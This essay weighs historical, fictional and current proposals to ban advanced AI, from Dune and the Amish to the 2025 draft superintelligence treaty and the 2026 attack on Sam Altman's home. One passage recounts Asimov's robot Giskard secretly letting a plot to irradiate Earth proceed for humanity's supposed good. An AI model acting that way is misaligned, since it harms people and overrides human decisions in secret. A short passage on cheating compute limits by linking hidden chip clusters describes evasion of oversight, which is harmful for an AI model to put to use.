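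Nuclear weapons do seem to carry some stigma, since changing only the type of bomb reduced support by about twelve points. But killing twenty times as many people reduced it by only another eight, and the taboo is weak if half the public would set it aside to save soldiers. This attitude is not only American. In surveys in the United States and India that Lawfare describes, between 37% and 54% supported nuclear use even when a foreign country was responsible, although none of the imagined targets could have retaliated with nuclear weapons.

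There are reasons not to rely too heavily on these results. Someone answering a questionnaire doesn't have to kill anybody and might recoil from a real decision, though a real war could equally make people angrier and more willing. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), which reports newer experiments with versions of the Iran story, finds no general human attitude to nuclear weapons because so much depends on the situation and the individual. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, a review essay, accepts that the surveys are impressive evidence but calls the theory behind them problematic. Tannenwald's case also rests largely on how leaders and institutions behave, which public surveys can't settle. But she does count public opinion as evidence for the taboo, so her supporters can't ignore it.

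The surveys probably show that fear and habit have done more than horror to prevent the use of nuclear weapons. The long peace is also weaker evidence for a lasting taboo than it looks, because a norm with a 3.6% chance of breaking each year would still have about a 5% chance of surviving the 81 years since 1945. For a ban to have an even chance of lasting ten thousand years, its annual risk of breaking would have to be about five hundred times lower. People would also be more tempted to break a taboo on thinking machines, since these could be useful to almost anyone on any day, while a nuclear weapon is useful only in a war or a crisis.

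### The Amish

The Amish, a Christian group with more than 400,000 members in North America, have limited technology by religious rule for over a century. Each church district, usually a few dozen families, follows its own *Ordnung*, a mostly unwritten set of rules, so neighbouring districts can reach different decisions about the same device. Twice a year, before taking communion, members must affirm that they agree with the *Ordnung*.

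The sociologist Donald Kraybill, who studied the Amish for decades, explains their compromises over technology as ways to get some benefit from a machine without letting it divide the community. Most Amish won't own a car but will pay a neighbour to drive them. Owning cars would make it easy to live far from relatives, whereas hiring a driver is expensive and inconvenient enough that people mostly stay near home. The Amish also refuse electricity from the public grid, yet many use batteries, solar panels and tools that run on compressed air. In Pennsylvania, church leaders turned against telephones in the home around 1910, partly because of gossip, and later let families share one in a shed.

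Amish bans on technology are not taboos in the strict sense, because the Amish weigh benefits and harms. They often watch how a new device affects the families who try it before they decide. An Amish district can also change its rules openly, without having to pretend that a useful machine is a spirit, as the Mechanicus does. Religion keeps members obedient to the rules. Adults promise at baptism to obey the church, and those who break the promise and won't repent may find that their own relatives refuse to eat with them. Yet most children who grow up Amish choose to join, and the population doubles about every twenty years.

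Chaudhary (2024), in *The Future and the Artificial*, wants something similar from an Islamic perspective. In his good future with AI, individuals and communities can still refuse it. The Amish have shown that this is possible with telephones and cars, whose effects at home depend largely on whether a family has one. Refusal would be much less useful against a superintelligence, which could affect an Amish farm without the consent of anyone there. The Amish also rely on outsiders who build the roads, staff the hospitals and defend the country, and who don't have to follow the *Ordnung*.

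## Whether a ban stops progress

A civilisation that banned thinking machines everywhere would, unlike the Amish, have no outsiders to invent things for it. *Dune* suggests the result would be bleak. Ten thousand years after the Butlerian Jihad, people still serve dukes and the best soldiers fight with knives.

Krašovec (2024) argues in *The World of Dune as an Alternate Future Without AI* that a real society without AI would probably resemble Dune's feudal society. Krašovec calls that society "a likely or even necessary future outcome" of preventing the rise of intelligent machines.

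### Krašovec's argument

Ordinary computers do exactly what their programmers tell them, and Krašovec calls them perfect slaves. He asks why anyone would go further and build machines that think for themselves, with all the risks that brings. His answer is competition, and the rest of his argument follows from it:

1. Under capitalism, firms compete, so they adopt anything that makes them faster, whatever the ethical objections.
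2. More intelligent machines make firms faster, so capitalism always pushes towards them.
3. A ban on AI can therefore last only in a society that isn't capitalist.
4. Without capitalism, society goes back to castes, noble families and monopolies that a ruler hands out, and war becomes the main form of politics.
5. Without competition between firms, the economy stops growing. War still drives some invention, and people otherwise work on improving their own minds and bodies.

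Krašovec's argument explains why a ban might change politics as well as technology, which makes it better than the usual complaint that people without AI would run out of ideas. He doesn't claim that everything in *Dune* has stopped, and he rather admires its mixture of advanced machines and martial purpose.

Competition pushes firms towards better machines, as Butler's Erewhonian author saw, but a law that binds all firms protects the scrupulous ones from their rivals. Slavery was still profitable for slave owners when Britain and the United States abolished it in the nineteenth century, and both countries stayed capitalist and grew richer. In 1987 governments agreed to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and manufacturers switched to others. Krašovec could reply that a substitute was available in both cases. He quotes Oscar Wilde's opinion that civilisation needs slaves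 and that machines should take their place. AI would be harder to replace, so a ban under capitalism would be difficult but not impossible.

He defines intelligence as the ability to make independent decisions that suit one's surroundings. A mechanical saw would not stop for a kitten, and a computer-controlled saw would stop only if someone had programmed it to. By this definition, even a very simple robot that senses its surroundings and adjusts is intelligent, while the most powerful conventional computer is not. A country that banned only machines that are intelligent in this sense could keep spreadsheets, databases and most of the internet. It might resemble the 1990s, which were capitalist and changed quickly. The people of *Dune* gave up ordinary computers as well, so their history is weak evidence about a society that gives up only AI.

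A more serious problem is that military rivals compete just as firms do. Krašovec says that war drove the development of his own examples of invention in *Dune*, which include ornithopters (aircraft with flapping wings) and the hunter-seeker that nearly kills Paul. A duke at war has at least as much reason as a manufacturer to want a machine that plans better than his enemy's mentat. The Soviet Union had no competing private firms, yet it built computers, partly because it feared American weapons. If military competition doesn't break the ban in *Dune*, something else must be protecting it, presumably the taboo and each house's fear of the others. But a strong enough taboo might also hold in a capitalist society, without anyone having to abolish capitalism.

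A society can also be non-capitalist without being feudal, as the Soviet Union was. Krašovec relies on the history of Europe before capitalism, when kings granted monopolies and nobles fought each other. A country that gave up capitalism now would still have mass education, modern medicine and a population used to voting. Herbert explained the dukes differently. According to O'Reilly, he thought feudalism was a natural condition that people fall into when some of them lead and the rest give up responsibility for their own decisions. He would therefore probably have expected a feudal society whether or not it had computers.

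Krašovec compares the empire with ancient Greece, where free men despised technical work and left it to slaves, so that only weapons developed freely. Historians might object that the Greeks also built water mills and a geared device for predicting eclipses. But if the comparison is right, it weakens his argument, because the Greeks had no AI to ban and a rigid hierarchy was apparently enough to hold technology back.

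### Could people run out of discoveries?

Past growth suggests that economies can grow without thinking machines. Income per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2% a year since about 1870, a rate that multiplies it by seven in a century. Roughly the first seventy of those years brought electric light, cars, aeroplanes, radio and penicillin, all before electronic computers existed.

A better argument for stagnation comes from economics. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, estimated that it took more than eighteen times as many researchers to keep doubling the density of computer chips every two years as it had in the early 1970s. If each advance takes more work than the last, steady progress needs a growing supply of researchers, whether human or artificial. A ban removes the artificial ones, and many countries already expect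 their populations to shrink. If the number of researchers fell by 1% a year forever, all future research would total only about a hundred years' work at today's level.

That could be a drawback of a permanent ban, but it doesn't explain *Dune*, whose empire has plenty of people. *Dune notes* quotes a passage in which Paul estimates that his holy war has killed sixty-one billion of them, yet the empire survives. A population that large should have produced a great many inventors in ten thousand years, so something must have discouraged them.

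### The "codified halt" in Dune

DiTommaso (1992) argues in *History and Historical Effect in Frank Herbert's Dune* that the Jihad brought technology to a "specialized and codified halt". His evidence includes an index of acceptable machines, the Spacing Guild's hold on higher mathematics, the near disappearance of atomic energy, and technical terms that are thousands of years old.

Only the index clearly follows from the ban. The commandment does not forbid studying mathematics, and the Guild has obvious commercial reasons to keep its knowledge secret. The noble houses still own atomic weapons, but a separate treaty bars their use against people.

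The knives in *Dune* are a poor sign of technological decline, because soldiers carry them in response to an invention, the personal shield. Shields stop bullets, and a laser that hits one can cause a nearly atomic explosion, so a slow blade is often the best weapon left. O'Reilly traces the idea to Herbert's story "Cease Fire" (1958), in which a soldier invents a way to detonate explosives from a distance and thinks he has ended war. More experienced officers expect the next war to involve cavalry, crossbows, poison gas and germs. A ban on thinking machines could similarly redirect invention without stopping it.

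DiTommaso points out in a note that soon after the revolt, the Landsraad, the assembly of noble houses, had already been meeting for two thousand years. He suspects that the empire also predates the ban. The Jihad may have made the aristocracy harder to remove, but it did not create the assembly.

His most useful evidence is how little the powerful groups know about one another in an empire whose social code demands "a place for every man and every man in his place". Thufir Hawat, the Atreides mentat, has served the family for three generations without suspecting what the Bene Gesserit can do. Neither the duke nor the Baron understands the Fremen, although each has a spy network. In such a society, a discovery in one school rarely reaches anyone who could combine it with a discovery in another.

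Paul shows what the empire lacked while mentat and Bene Gesserit training stayed separate. Rudd, in *Paul’s Empire*, stresses that nobody before him had received both, and that together they gave him abilities neither school could have predicted. She criticises DiTommaso for making too much of Paul's career follow from the Jihad. She seems right, because the schools had existed side by side under the same ban for thousands of years, and only secrecy and rank had kept anyone from combining them.

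### The ban or the monopolies?

The ban helps to explain the empire's monopolies, because ships without computers need navigators, who need melange. But the ban didn't put all the melange on one planet, Arrakis, or all the navigators in one organisation. With five such planets and ten rival guilds, there could have been fierce competition for passengers under the same ban.

Herbert also blames the navigators' limited view of the future. In a passage that DiTommaso quotes, they have always chosen "the clear, safe course that leads ever downward into stagnation". This habit would seriously handicap inventors, because most experiments fail and people who avoid every failure they foresee will try very few. One commentator in *Dune notes* adds that the great powers all had too much to lose to want change, and suspects that the Guild restricted exploration for this reason.

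Paul's son Leto II makes the stagnation worse on purpose. By the time of *God Emperor of Dune*, he has become a hybrid of man and sandworm, the creature that produces melange. The other worms are extinct, and he owns all the remaining melange. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2022) explains this through the novel's own comparison with "hydraulic despotism", rule through control of the water supply. Leto lets almost nobody leave their planet, and most people can travel only as far as they can walk. When the latest copy of Duncan Idaho asks whether any frontier is left, Leto answers that humankind is "like a single-celled creature, bound together by a dangerous glue".

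This is part of the Golden Path, his plan to save humanity from extinction. He wants people to become so desperate to travel that they will scatter in every direction when he dies. Suppose a disaster has an even chance of destroying any one group. If everyone belongs to a single group, the chance of extinction is one half. With ten groups it is about one in a thousand, as long as each group's fate is independent of the others. Machines that hunted people from world to world would remove that independence. Leto therefore also breeds people who don't appear in anyone's visions of the future, beginning with Siona, so that no hunter can use such visions to find everyone.

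The plan succeeds, and after Leto's death people spread over so many worlds that nobody can count them. The commandment is in force before and throughout his reign, and nobody repeals it afterwards. But people become free to move, which suggests that the monopoly on travel did more than the ban to hold the empire back.

The evidence is somewhat mixed, because an Ixian machine that can steer starships helped to end the Guild's monopoly, and that machine violates at least the spirit of the commandment. But by *Heretics of Dune* (1984), the Tleilaxu, who specialise in biology, have learned to make melange in tanks, which breaks the dependence on Arrakis without any thinking machine. This took them thousands of years, perhaps because the powers that profited from the old supply had no reason to want a new one.

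Leto makes humanity safer from any one disaster by scattering it across many worlds that lose contact with each other. But nobody can inspect all those worlds, so he gives up most of the hope of preventing another thinking machine. There is also little reason to think his method would work outside the novels. His subjects inherit their ancestors' memories, so 3,500 years of boredom can leave them with a lasting urge to travel. Real people might get used to staying at home.

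### Asimov's Spacers and Settlers

In Isaac Asimov's later robot novels, the people with robots are the ones who decline. Emigrants from Earth have founded fifty "Spacer" worlds, where robots do most of the work. Spacers live for centuries, have few children and bar further immigrants from Earth. Solaria, the most extreme of these worlds, has about ten thousand robots per person, and neighbours can hardly bear to be in the same room.

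In *The Naked Sun* (1957), Elijah Baley, a detective from Earth, consults Solaria's only sociologist, who taught himself the subject and has no colleagues to correct him. Baley decides that the Solarians have given up cooperation between people, which he considers more valuable than any tool.

*Robots and Empire* (1985) takes place about two centuries later. New emigrants from Earth, the Settlers, are colonising planets without robots, while Solaria appears to have no people left. The Settlers' descendants eventually fill the galaxy with quadrillions of people. If Asimov is right, a society can grow very well without thinking machines. The Settlers are also keen traders, which suggests that such a society can be commercial, contrary to what Krašovec says.

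The Settlers have only a partial ban. They distrust robots and don't want to depend on them, but avoiding them seems to be more a custom than a law with penalties. D.G. Baley, a Settler captain descended from the detective, goes to Solaria hoping to capture abandoned robots, which a firm believer in a ban would destroy. The Settlers also keep starships and other advanced machinery, so they have given up much less than the people of *Dune*.

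Robots may not be the Spacers' main problem either. A society with closed borders, few children and scientists who work alone could decline without robots. Asimov also had a practical reason to write robots out of his fiction. His 1940s stories described a galactic empire without them, and by the 1980s he was trying to join those stories to his robot novels. In *The Caves of Steel* (1954), written before he had this problem, some characters hope that people and robots will settle new planets together.

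Human independence in *Robots and Empire* also depends heavily on a machine. Giskard, a telepathic robot, learns of a plot to make Earth radioactive and lets a slow version of it go ahead, because it believes that people will recover their energy only if they have to leave. Giskard turns out to be right, but the novel is a poor example of progress without thinking machines, because a robot secretly drove people off Earth.

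In *Foundation* (1951), the robot-free empire is falling apart after about twelve thousand years. The mathematician Hari Seldon blames bureaucracy, lost initiative, rigid castes and stifled curiosity, a description that fits the empire in *Dune* almost as well.

### A friendly separation

Becky Chambers's novella *A Psalm for the Wild-Built* (2021) takes place on Panga, a moon where factory robots became conscious centuries ago and stopped working. In an excerpt on Worlds Without End, a monk writes that these machines were "seemingly no more complex than a pocket computer" and that nobody has found out why they woke up. People and robots made an agreement, the Parting Promise, and the robots went to live in the wilderness. According to Strange Horizons, the agreement lets robots come back if and however they choose, but people may not make the first contact.

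People then rebuilt their society around sustainability and care, according to Best (2023) in *Review of A Psalm for the Wild-Built*. They live in small communities and leave much of the land wild. They still have computers, but each one lasts a lifetime. Dex, the main character, is a monk who travels between villages, serving tea and listening to people's troubles. WNYC's *A Monk And A Robot Meet In A Forest* notes that people in this world will build a beautiful mobile home for someone who needs one and ask for nothing in return.

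The Promise resembles a permanent ban in that it has no end date and people can't revoke it. But it exists to protect the freedom of the robots, who quit working for people, and not because anyone on Panga decided they were too dangerous to keep. It is less clear whether anyone may build a new robot, though one would be a bad investment because it might become conscious and leave.

The people of Panga seem to have given up capitalism along with their robots, as Krašovec would expect. But they have no castes, noble families or wars, which contradicts the other half of his argument. Military competition isn't a problem for them because they have no hostile neighbours.

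Chambers mostly assumes that her characters are kind, and she doesn't explain why nobody takes advantage of them. She says little about who does the unpleasant work or what happens in a bad harvest. The WNYC reviewer, who liked the book, thought occasional reminders of modern life felt "like cracks in a façade". *Dune* is much less pleasant, but Herbert does more to show who benefits from its institutions and why they last.

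### Openness, machines and the value of change

The table compares these societies by their use of thinking machines and by their openness, meaning how freely people can travel, compete and share what they know.

| Society | Thinking machines | Openness | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empire in *Dune* | Banned | Low | Little changes for ten thousand years |
| Leto II's empire | Banned, though Ix cheats | Very low | Stagnation deepens |
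| Humanity after Leto II | Still banned, but hard to police | Much higher | People spread beyond counting |
| Spacer worlds | Robots do most of the work | Low | Decline |
| Settler worlds | Very few | High | They fill the galaxy |
| Late empire in *Foundation* | Almost none | Low | Collapse |
| Panga | None in human lands | High, with little competition | People are comfortable, and few seem to want growth |

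In these stories, growth is tied much more closely to openness than to machines. The three novelists chose the outcomes, so their stories can't prove whether a ban stops progress. Still, Herbert and Asimov agree on what makes an empire decay, even though Herbert disliked the politics of Asimov's *Foundation*. The history of growth before computers supports their view better than the novels do.

That history may be a poor guide to the future, though. Earlier machines helped people do research, while AI can increasingly do the research itself. If machines become much better than people at making discoveries, banning them would be like closing the best universities. An open society would probably still make progress, but it might wait centuries for a cure it could have had in ten years. Krašovec may be wrong about dukes and castes but still right that a ban would greatly delay progress.

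Whether that loss is acceptable depends partly on how much people value change. Dex has a comfortable life and useful work but still feels restless. Mosscap, the robot Dex meets in the wilderness, answers that living things don't have to justify their existence by being useful. Someone could similarly argue that societies don't have to justify theirs by growing. Herbert seems to have had doubts about progress himself. Krašovec and Rudd both quote a remark in *Dune* that the concept of progress shields people "from the terrors of the future".

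Herbert had a reason to value change even if nobody enjoys it. O'Reilly explains that Herbert thought about civilisations as an ecologist would. An ecosystem survives a shock because it is diverse and some of its species can adapt, while a civilisation tends to seek security by making everything the same. On this view, a static society could be happy for a thousand years and then collapse at the first shock it hadn't prepared for. This is a good argument against uniformity but a weaker one for rapid change, since a society that changes very fast can create dangers faster than it learns to deal with them.

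The harm from stopping progress also depends on when it stops. Around 1800, roughly four in ten children died before age five, compared with fewer than one in twenty-five today. A society that had stopped inventing then would have been a terrible place, even if its people were content. One that stopped now would lose less, but it would still have incurable diseases.

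## How Dune's ban is used in the argument over real AI

Since about 2021, people arguing about real AI have used the name "Butlerian Jihad" for almost any attempt to restrain it, from a worldwide treaty to an internet forum's rule against AI-generated pictures. Some use it as a rallying cry and others as an insult. The main proposals now before governments differ a good deal from the commandment in *Dune*, and the restrictions they propose would end once certain conditions were met.

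### From a joke to a demand

In 2021 the American writer James Poulos published *Human Forever*, a book critical of digital technology. He recalls in The Blaze's *Against the Butlerian Jihad!* that ever since, people have asked him when the real-life Jihad would come. Some assumed he wanted one, and a few called it the "Poulosian Jihad".

The phrase reached many more people in 2022, as programs that make pictures from written descriptions became widely available. According to *Butlerian Jihad*, a page on a website about internet memes, a tweet about the Jihad that March got more than 5,000 likes. In October someone tweeted praise for r/dune, a Dune forum on Reddit, for banning AI-generated art. The tweet ended "Butlerian Jihad indeed" and got 60,000 likes in five months. Many of the people who liked it were probably just enjoying the joke.

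In 2023, Compact, an American political magazine, published an essay that seriously called for jihad against AI. The open letter of that March had asked for a six-month pause, but the essay proposes an indefinite ban that would permanently prohibit advanced AI in many industries. The writer is mainly worried about jobs, and argues that the protection from foreign competition that voters on the left and right want would be worth little if machines then took the same jobs. The writer also hopes a common enemy could unite office and manual workers.

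The essay's basic rule is that the more general, open-ended and human-like an AI is, the less permissible it should be. Data analysis and specialised AI in laboratories and factories would stay legal. The writer imagines "a peaceful, pre-emptive reformation" instead of an uprising.

This is closer to the commandment in *Dune* than most later proposals, because it also judges a machine partly by its likeness to a human mind. It therefore has a similar flaw, since a program that designs viruses could be dangerous without resembling a person at all, while one that writes birthday poems is very human-like and fairly harmless. The essay is also unclear about how long the ban should last. The writer calls the prohibition permanent, but later describes a "deep freeze" that would buy time for a peaceful transition to minds beyond the human, which would make it a pause, even if it lasted for centuries.

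Later writers have adapted the Jihad to their own politics. On the academic left, *A Butlerian Hauntology* connects it with Luddism, the movement of English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. On the right, The Blaze's *What 'Dune' teaches us about human achievement and the dangers of AI* says the Jihad began when a machine ordered an abortion. That story comes from *The Dune Encyclopedia*, not Herbert's novels, but it probably means more to conservative readers than Mohiam's remark about men with machines.

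The phrase also makes it easy to dismiss people. In the days after the Pope published a letter on AI in May 2026, ChinaTalk's *Render Unto Caesar, Not Unto Claude* complained of "half-baked takes" by "everyone from Dean Ball to Butlerian jihadists". Ball is a former White House adviser on AI, so the complaint wasn't only about people who want restraint. But "jihadist" is a damaging label for them because it likens someone who wants safety tests to a mob that destroyed every computer it could find.

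It is sometimes hard to tell whether people who cite Dune's ban are joking. The Mary Sue, a pop culture website, describes an online argument over a post whose writer had apparently used AI to discuss Herbert's warning about handing one's thinking to machines. Some readers thought the post was excellent satire. Another hoped it was satire but doubted it, and wrote that we need the Butlerian Jihad now.

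### Critics of technology who reject the Jihad

Poulos strongly opposes a real Jihad, although he also distrusts the technology companies. He points out that humanity had to destroy Earth with nuclear weapons to beat its machines, but this happens in the prequels, so it is a poor objection to people who have Herbert's own version in mind. His better argument is that in a holy war, people who believe everything is at stake come to think that any means is sacred. He blames this belief for centuries of slaughter in the West and much of the West's progress in weapons. He also criticises jihad as a product of Islam, whose God he describes as demanding only submission. That is unfair to a religion whose scripture repeatedly calls God merciful.

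Poulos wants people to press the "off" button freely instead of fighting a war, and to be for humanity more than against machines. This would avoid bloodshed, but it doesn't solve the problem of competition that Butler's Erewhonian author identified. Someone who switches off still lives in a world that other people's machines are changing.

He also associates the Jihad with talk of airstrikes on data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI. In the best-known example, a March 2023 article in *Time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Yudkowsky was describing how governments might enforce an international agreement. This is more like how some states have treated other countries' nuclear programmes than like a popular revolt, but it could still start a war.

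McBryde (2026), writing from the left in *The Butlerian Jihad Has Begun*, objects that people misread the phrase. He considers the Jihad a war "on technocracy, not technology", and warns that it gives nobody permission for private violence. He adds that the revolt led to a stagnant feudal society and that Herbert's last reference to it is about mobs. His reading fits Mohiam's speech well, but he goes too far in claiming that the tools were never the target. Leto says that the Jihad was against the machines as well as a machine-attitude, and the crowds did destroy machines.

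### The papal encyclical of May 2026

On 25 May 2026 Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas* ("magnificent humanity"), his first encyclical, a letter of high authority on Catholic teaching. It is more than 42,000 words long, and much of it concerns AI. McBryde reports that users of Instagram and X announced that the Pope had finally declared the Butlerian Jihad. Garland, in *The Pope has declared holy war on AI*, thought the opening sounded like the start of a new Butlerian Jihad. Reading the letter also became fashionable. Fortune (2026) describes an Instagram video, viewed more than three million times, of two friends studying the printed pages over margaritas.

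Leo opens by writing that humanity must choose between building a new Tower of Babel and building a city where God and people live together. But he also says that technology is not "inherently evil" and that, in practice, it takes on the character of the people who design, finance, regulate and use it. He worries about private companies holding too much of it and about treating people as sets of performance figures.

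Leo asks for robust regulation, according to PBS. His firmest rule, on war, is that it is "not permissible" to entrust lethal and irreversible decisions to AI. At the Vatican presentation he also said that AI "demands to be disarmed", by which he meant freeing it from the thinking that makes it an instrument of domination and death, not destroying it.

The people who called the letter a Butlerian Jihad were wrong about its demands. Its rule on lethal decisions comes closest to Herbert's commandment because it has no end date, but it restricts what people may let a machine decide, however intelligent the machine is. An army could obey the rule while owning a very capable AI, or break it with a crude one. The Vatican also invited Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, to speak at the presentation, which suggests it wasn't declaring war on AI.

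The comparison between Pope Leo XIV and Dune is stronger on their reasons for concern. Leo's worry about a few companies controlling AI is close to Mohiam's complaint about "other men with machines". In a round-up of reactions, the Catholic Herald (2026) approves of TechCrunch's view that AI was only the occasion for discussing older problems. The Pope took his name partly from Leo XIII, whose 1891 encyclical responded to the Industrial Revolution by defending fair wages and workers' associations, without calling for factories to be abolished.

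### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026, about six weeks before the encyclical, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, setting fire to an outside gate. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026) reported that, according to court documents, he had written about AI's risk to humanity and "our impending extinction".

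Prosecutors allege that he then went to OpenAI's headquarters and told guards he wanted to burn down the building and kill everyone inside. They say he was carrying a list of AI executives' names and addresses. Nobody was hurt. His lawyer called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026).

On 5 May he pleaded not guilty to two counts of attempted murder and nine other state charges (The Next Web, 2026). He also faces federal charges. In June police were trying to identify a young woman who had asked his hotel for a late checkout, because they thought she might have helped him (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*).

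At a hearing on 8 July, covered in ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears* (2026), his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment. His diagnosis could make him eligible for diversion, which lets some defendants get treatment instead of a conviction, but the defence was not pursuing it at that point. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether the evidence justified a trial.

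His username on the chat service Discord was "Butlerian Jihadist". He had taken part in online forums connected with PauseAI and Stop AI, two groups that campaign against the development of more powerful AI. PauseAI condemned the attack, and both groups stressed that they are nonviolent.

There is no good evidence that Herbert's books caused the attack. McBryde writes that it struck the first blow in the Butlerian Jihad, but this reads far too much into a username. People usually choose such names to advertise opinions they already have, and by 2026 someone could pick up this phrase without opening a novel. The court documents show a fear of extinction, which many people share without attacking anyone, and which has little to do with Mohiam's or Leto's reasons for the revolt.

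### The main proposals

The most prominent proposals to stop advanced AI are for laws and treaties. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that people can develop it safely and controllably. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon.

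A month later, Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid anyone from training an AI with more than 10²⁴ operations (single steps such as an addition or a multiplication). Outside researchers estimate that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about twenty times as many. The draft also forbids research that would bring superintelligence closer or make violations harder to detect.

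The draft would require countries to register any group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s, an Nvidia AI chip, and keep it where inspectors can monitor it. Sixteen H100s running at a typical 40% of their maximum speed would take about five years to reach the limit for a single training run, so small research groups could keep their computers with little danger.

In March 2026 the American senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to halt construction of new AI data centres until Congress passes laws to make AI safe, share its gains with workers and protect people from higher electricity bills and environmental damage. Sanders argues that democracy needs time to catch up with the technology.

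The table compares these proposals and the *Compact* essay with three fictional bans.

| Ban or proposal | Reason | Rule | Duration | Enforcement | What stays allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dune* | People with machines enslaved the rest | No machine in the likeness of a human mind | For good | Religion, and rivals' fear of one another | Simple devices and trained people |
| *Neuromancer* | Fear of a mind nobody could control | No AI may grow beyond set limits | No end date | Police, and a weapon wired to each AI | Less capable AI |
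| *Mass Effect* | The geth killed millions of their makers | No self-aware AI | No end date | Police and fines | Virtual intelligences and licensed research |
| Compact essay, 2023 | Lost jobs, and possibly human survival | The more general and human-like, the less permissible | Permanent, though also meant to buy time | National codes for each industry | Specialised AI, and AI for defence |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Dangers from lost jobs to extinction | No development of superintelligence | Until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Not specified | All other AI |
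| Draft treaty, 2025 | Extinction, war and misuse | Limits on training, and no research towards superintelligence | Until development can continue without those dangers | Tracking of chips, inspections and, as a last resort, force | Existing AI and smaller new models |
| Sanders's bill, 2026 | Jobs, safety, electricity bills and the environment | No new AI data centres | Until Congress passes safeguards | American federal law | Existing data centres and the AI that runs in them |

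Among the four real proposals, only the *Compact* essay asks for a permanent ban, though not consistently. The other three are conditional, but a condition that is never met would make a ban permanent in practice. Scientists might never agree that superintelligence is safe, and opponents suspect that some supporters are counting on this. Supporters can reply that if nobody can show it is safe after decades of trying, that is a good reason not to build it. Sanders's condition is much easier to meet, since Congress could end the halt with ordinary legislation.

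### Where the comparison misleads

Most fictional bans follow a war or revolt, so their supporters can point to the dead. Supporters of the real proposals have to rely on forecasts because no comparable disaster has happened, which makes their case far more like the treatise in *Erewhon* than the Jihad in *Dune*. A law against something that hasn't happened yet is harder to pass, but people who aren't recovering from a disaster have more time to decide which machines are dangerous.

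*Dune* also suggests a world without computers, whereas the draft treaty restricts only the largest new systems and would allow a pocket calculator or an ordinary chess program. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 3 × 10²¹ operations to train, according to the research group Epoch AI, or roughly one three-hundredth of the limit. People could keep using many existing models, but developers could not train a new one for a 2026 AI agent, because even GPT-4 was over the limit.

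Still, the amount of computation is an imprecise way to separate narrow AI from general AI. ESM3, a 2024 protein-design model, took slightly more than 10²⁴ operations to train. The draft would let its international agency make exceptions for safe uses such as medical technology, so a model like ESM3 might qualify, but developers of systems that are less clearly safe would soon apply too.

Inspectors in the stories often have to decide whether something has a mind, while an inspector under the draft treaty would count chips and check what they are doing. This is much easier, because the largest data centres use as much electricity as a city and a handful of companies make nearly all the advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them with machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. A treaty could control supply at those few factories. In *Dune*, the planet Ix had a similar position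 and sold to everyone.

This advantage is greatest before a model is trained. A finished model is a file that fits on a few disks, and a thief needs far fewer chips to run it than its makers needed to train it. A country that joined the treaty after training a dangerous model would be much harder to inspect than one that had never started training one.

### Where it holds

The Statement on Superintelligence is as vague as the commandment in *Dune*. It describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all people on essentially all mental tasks, but a machine that did so on nine tasks in ten might be dangerous enough to ban. Developers also can't be sure what a training run will produce. It's unclear, too, whose support would count as public support, since Americans and Indians might disagree. The vagueness probably helped Hinton and Bannon to sign the same text, and a short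 statement has to leave details to others, but a government couldn't enforce this one as written.

The draft treaty avoids this by setting a numerical limit, much as the Erewhonians did with their 271 years, but such a limit can go out of date. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a language model of a given quality had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model as good as GPT-4 would fit under the limit in a little under three years, so the treaty also has to restrict research. Inspectors can count chips, but dangerous research may need only pencil and paper, so this part of the treaty would depend much more on whistleblowers and on scientists' willingness to obey.

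A country also has reasons to cheat. Sixteen H100s would need five years to reach the limit, but a hundred such groups, secretly linked, could in theory reach it in about eighteen days. The chips would cost about $50 million, which is very little for a government. Slow connections between distant sites would delay the work, but the owners of Wintermute and its sibling protected them with the same trick, keeping each half within the law. Fines alone would not deter a government that wanted to be the only one with superintelligence, so the draft allows countries to respond to a serious violation with sanctions, sabotage and even military action.

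The powerful get exemptions here too. The *Compact* essay would ban AI that threatens jobs but allow the defence AI needed to keep up with rivals such as China, and the writer hopes the two governments will keep such systems specialised. That is close to the Mercatoria's policy in *The Algebraist*, though the writer is open about it. Sanders's bill would let the companies that already own the most data centres keep them but stop new competitors from building any. The draft treaty has stricter limits, but the United States and China would have the most influence over it, and smaller countries might reasonably doubt that anyone would bomb a data centre in Nevada to enforce it.

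### The case for a ban and the case against

Yudkowsky and Soares give the strongest reason for a ban, which is that a mistake with superintelligence may be impossible to correct, whereas a government can repeal a needless ban. A law would also let companies that fear superintelligence stop developing it without losing out to their competitors, and it is easier to enforce while training requires huge numbers of chips. If algorithms keep improving, a country that waits for proof of danger may no longer be able to stop anyone.

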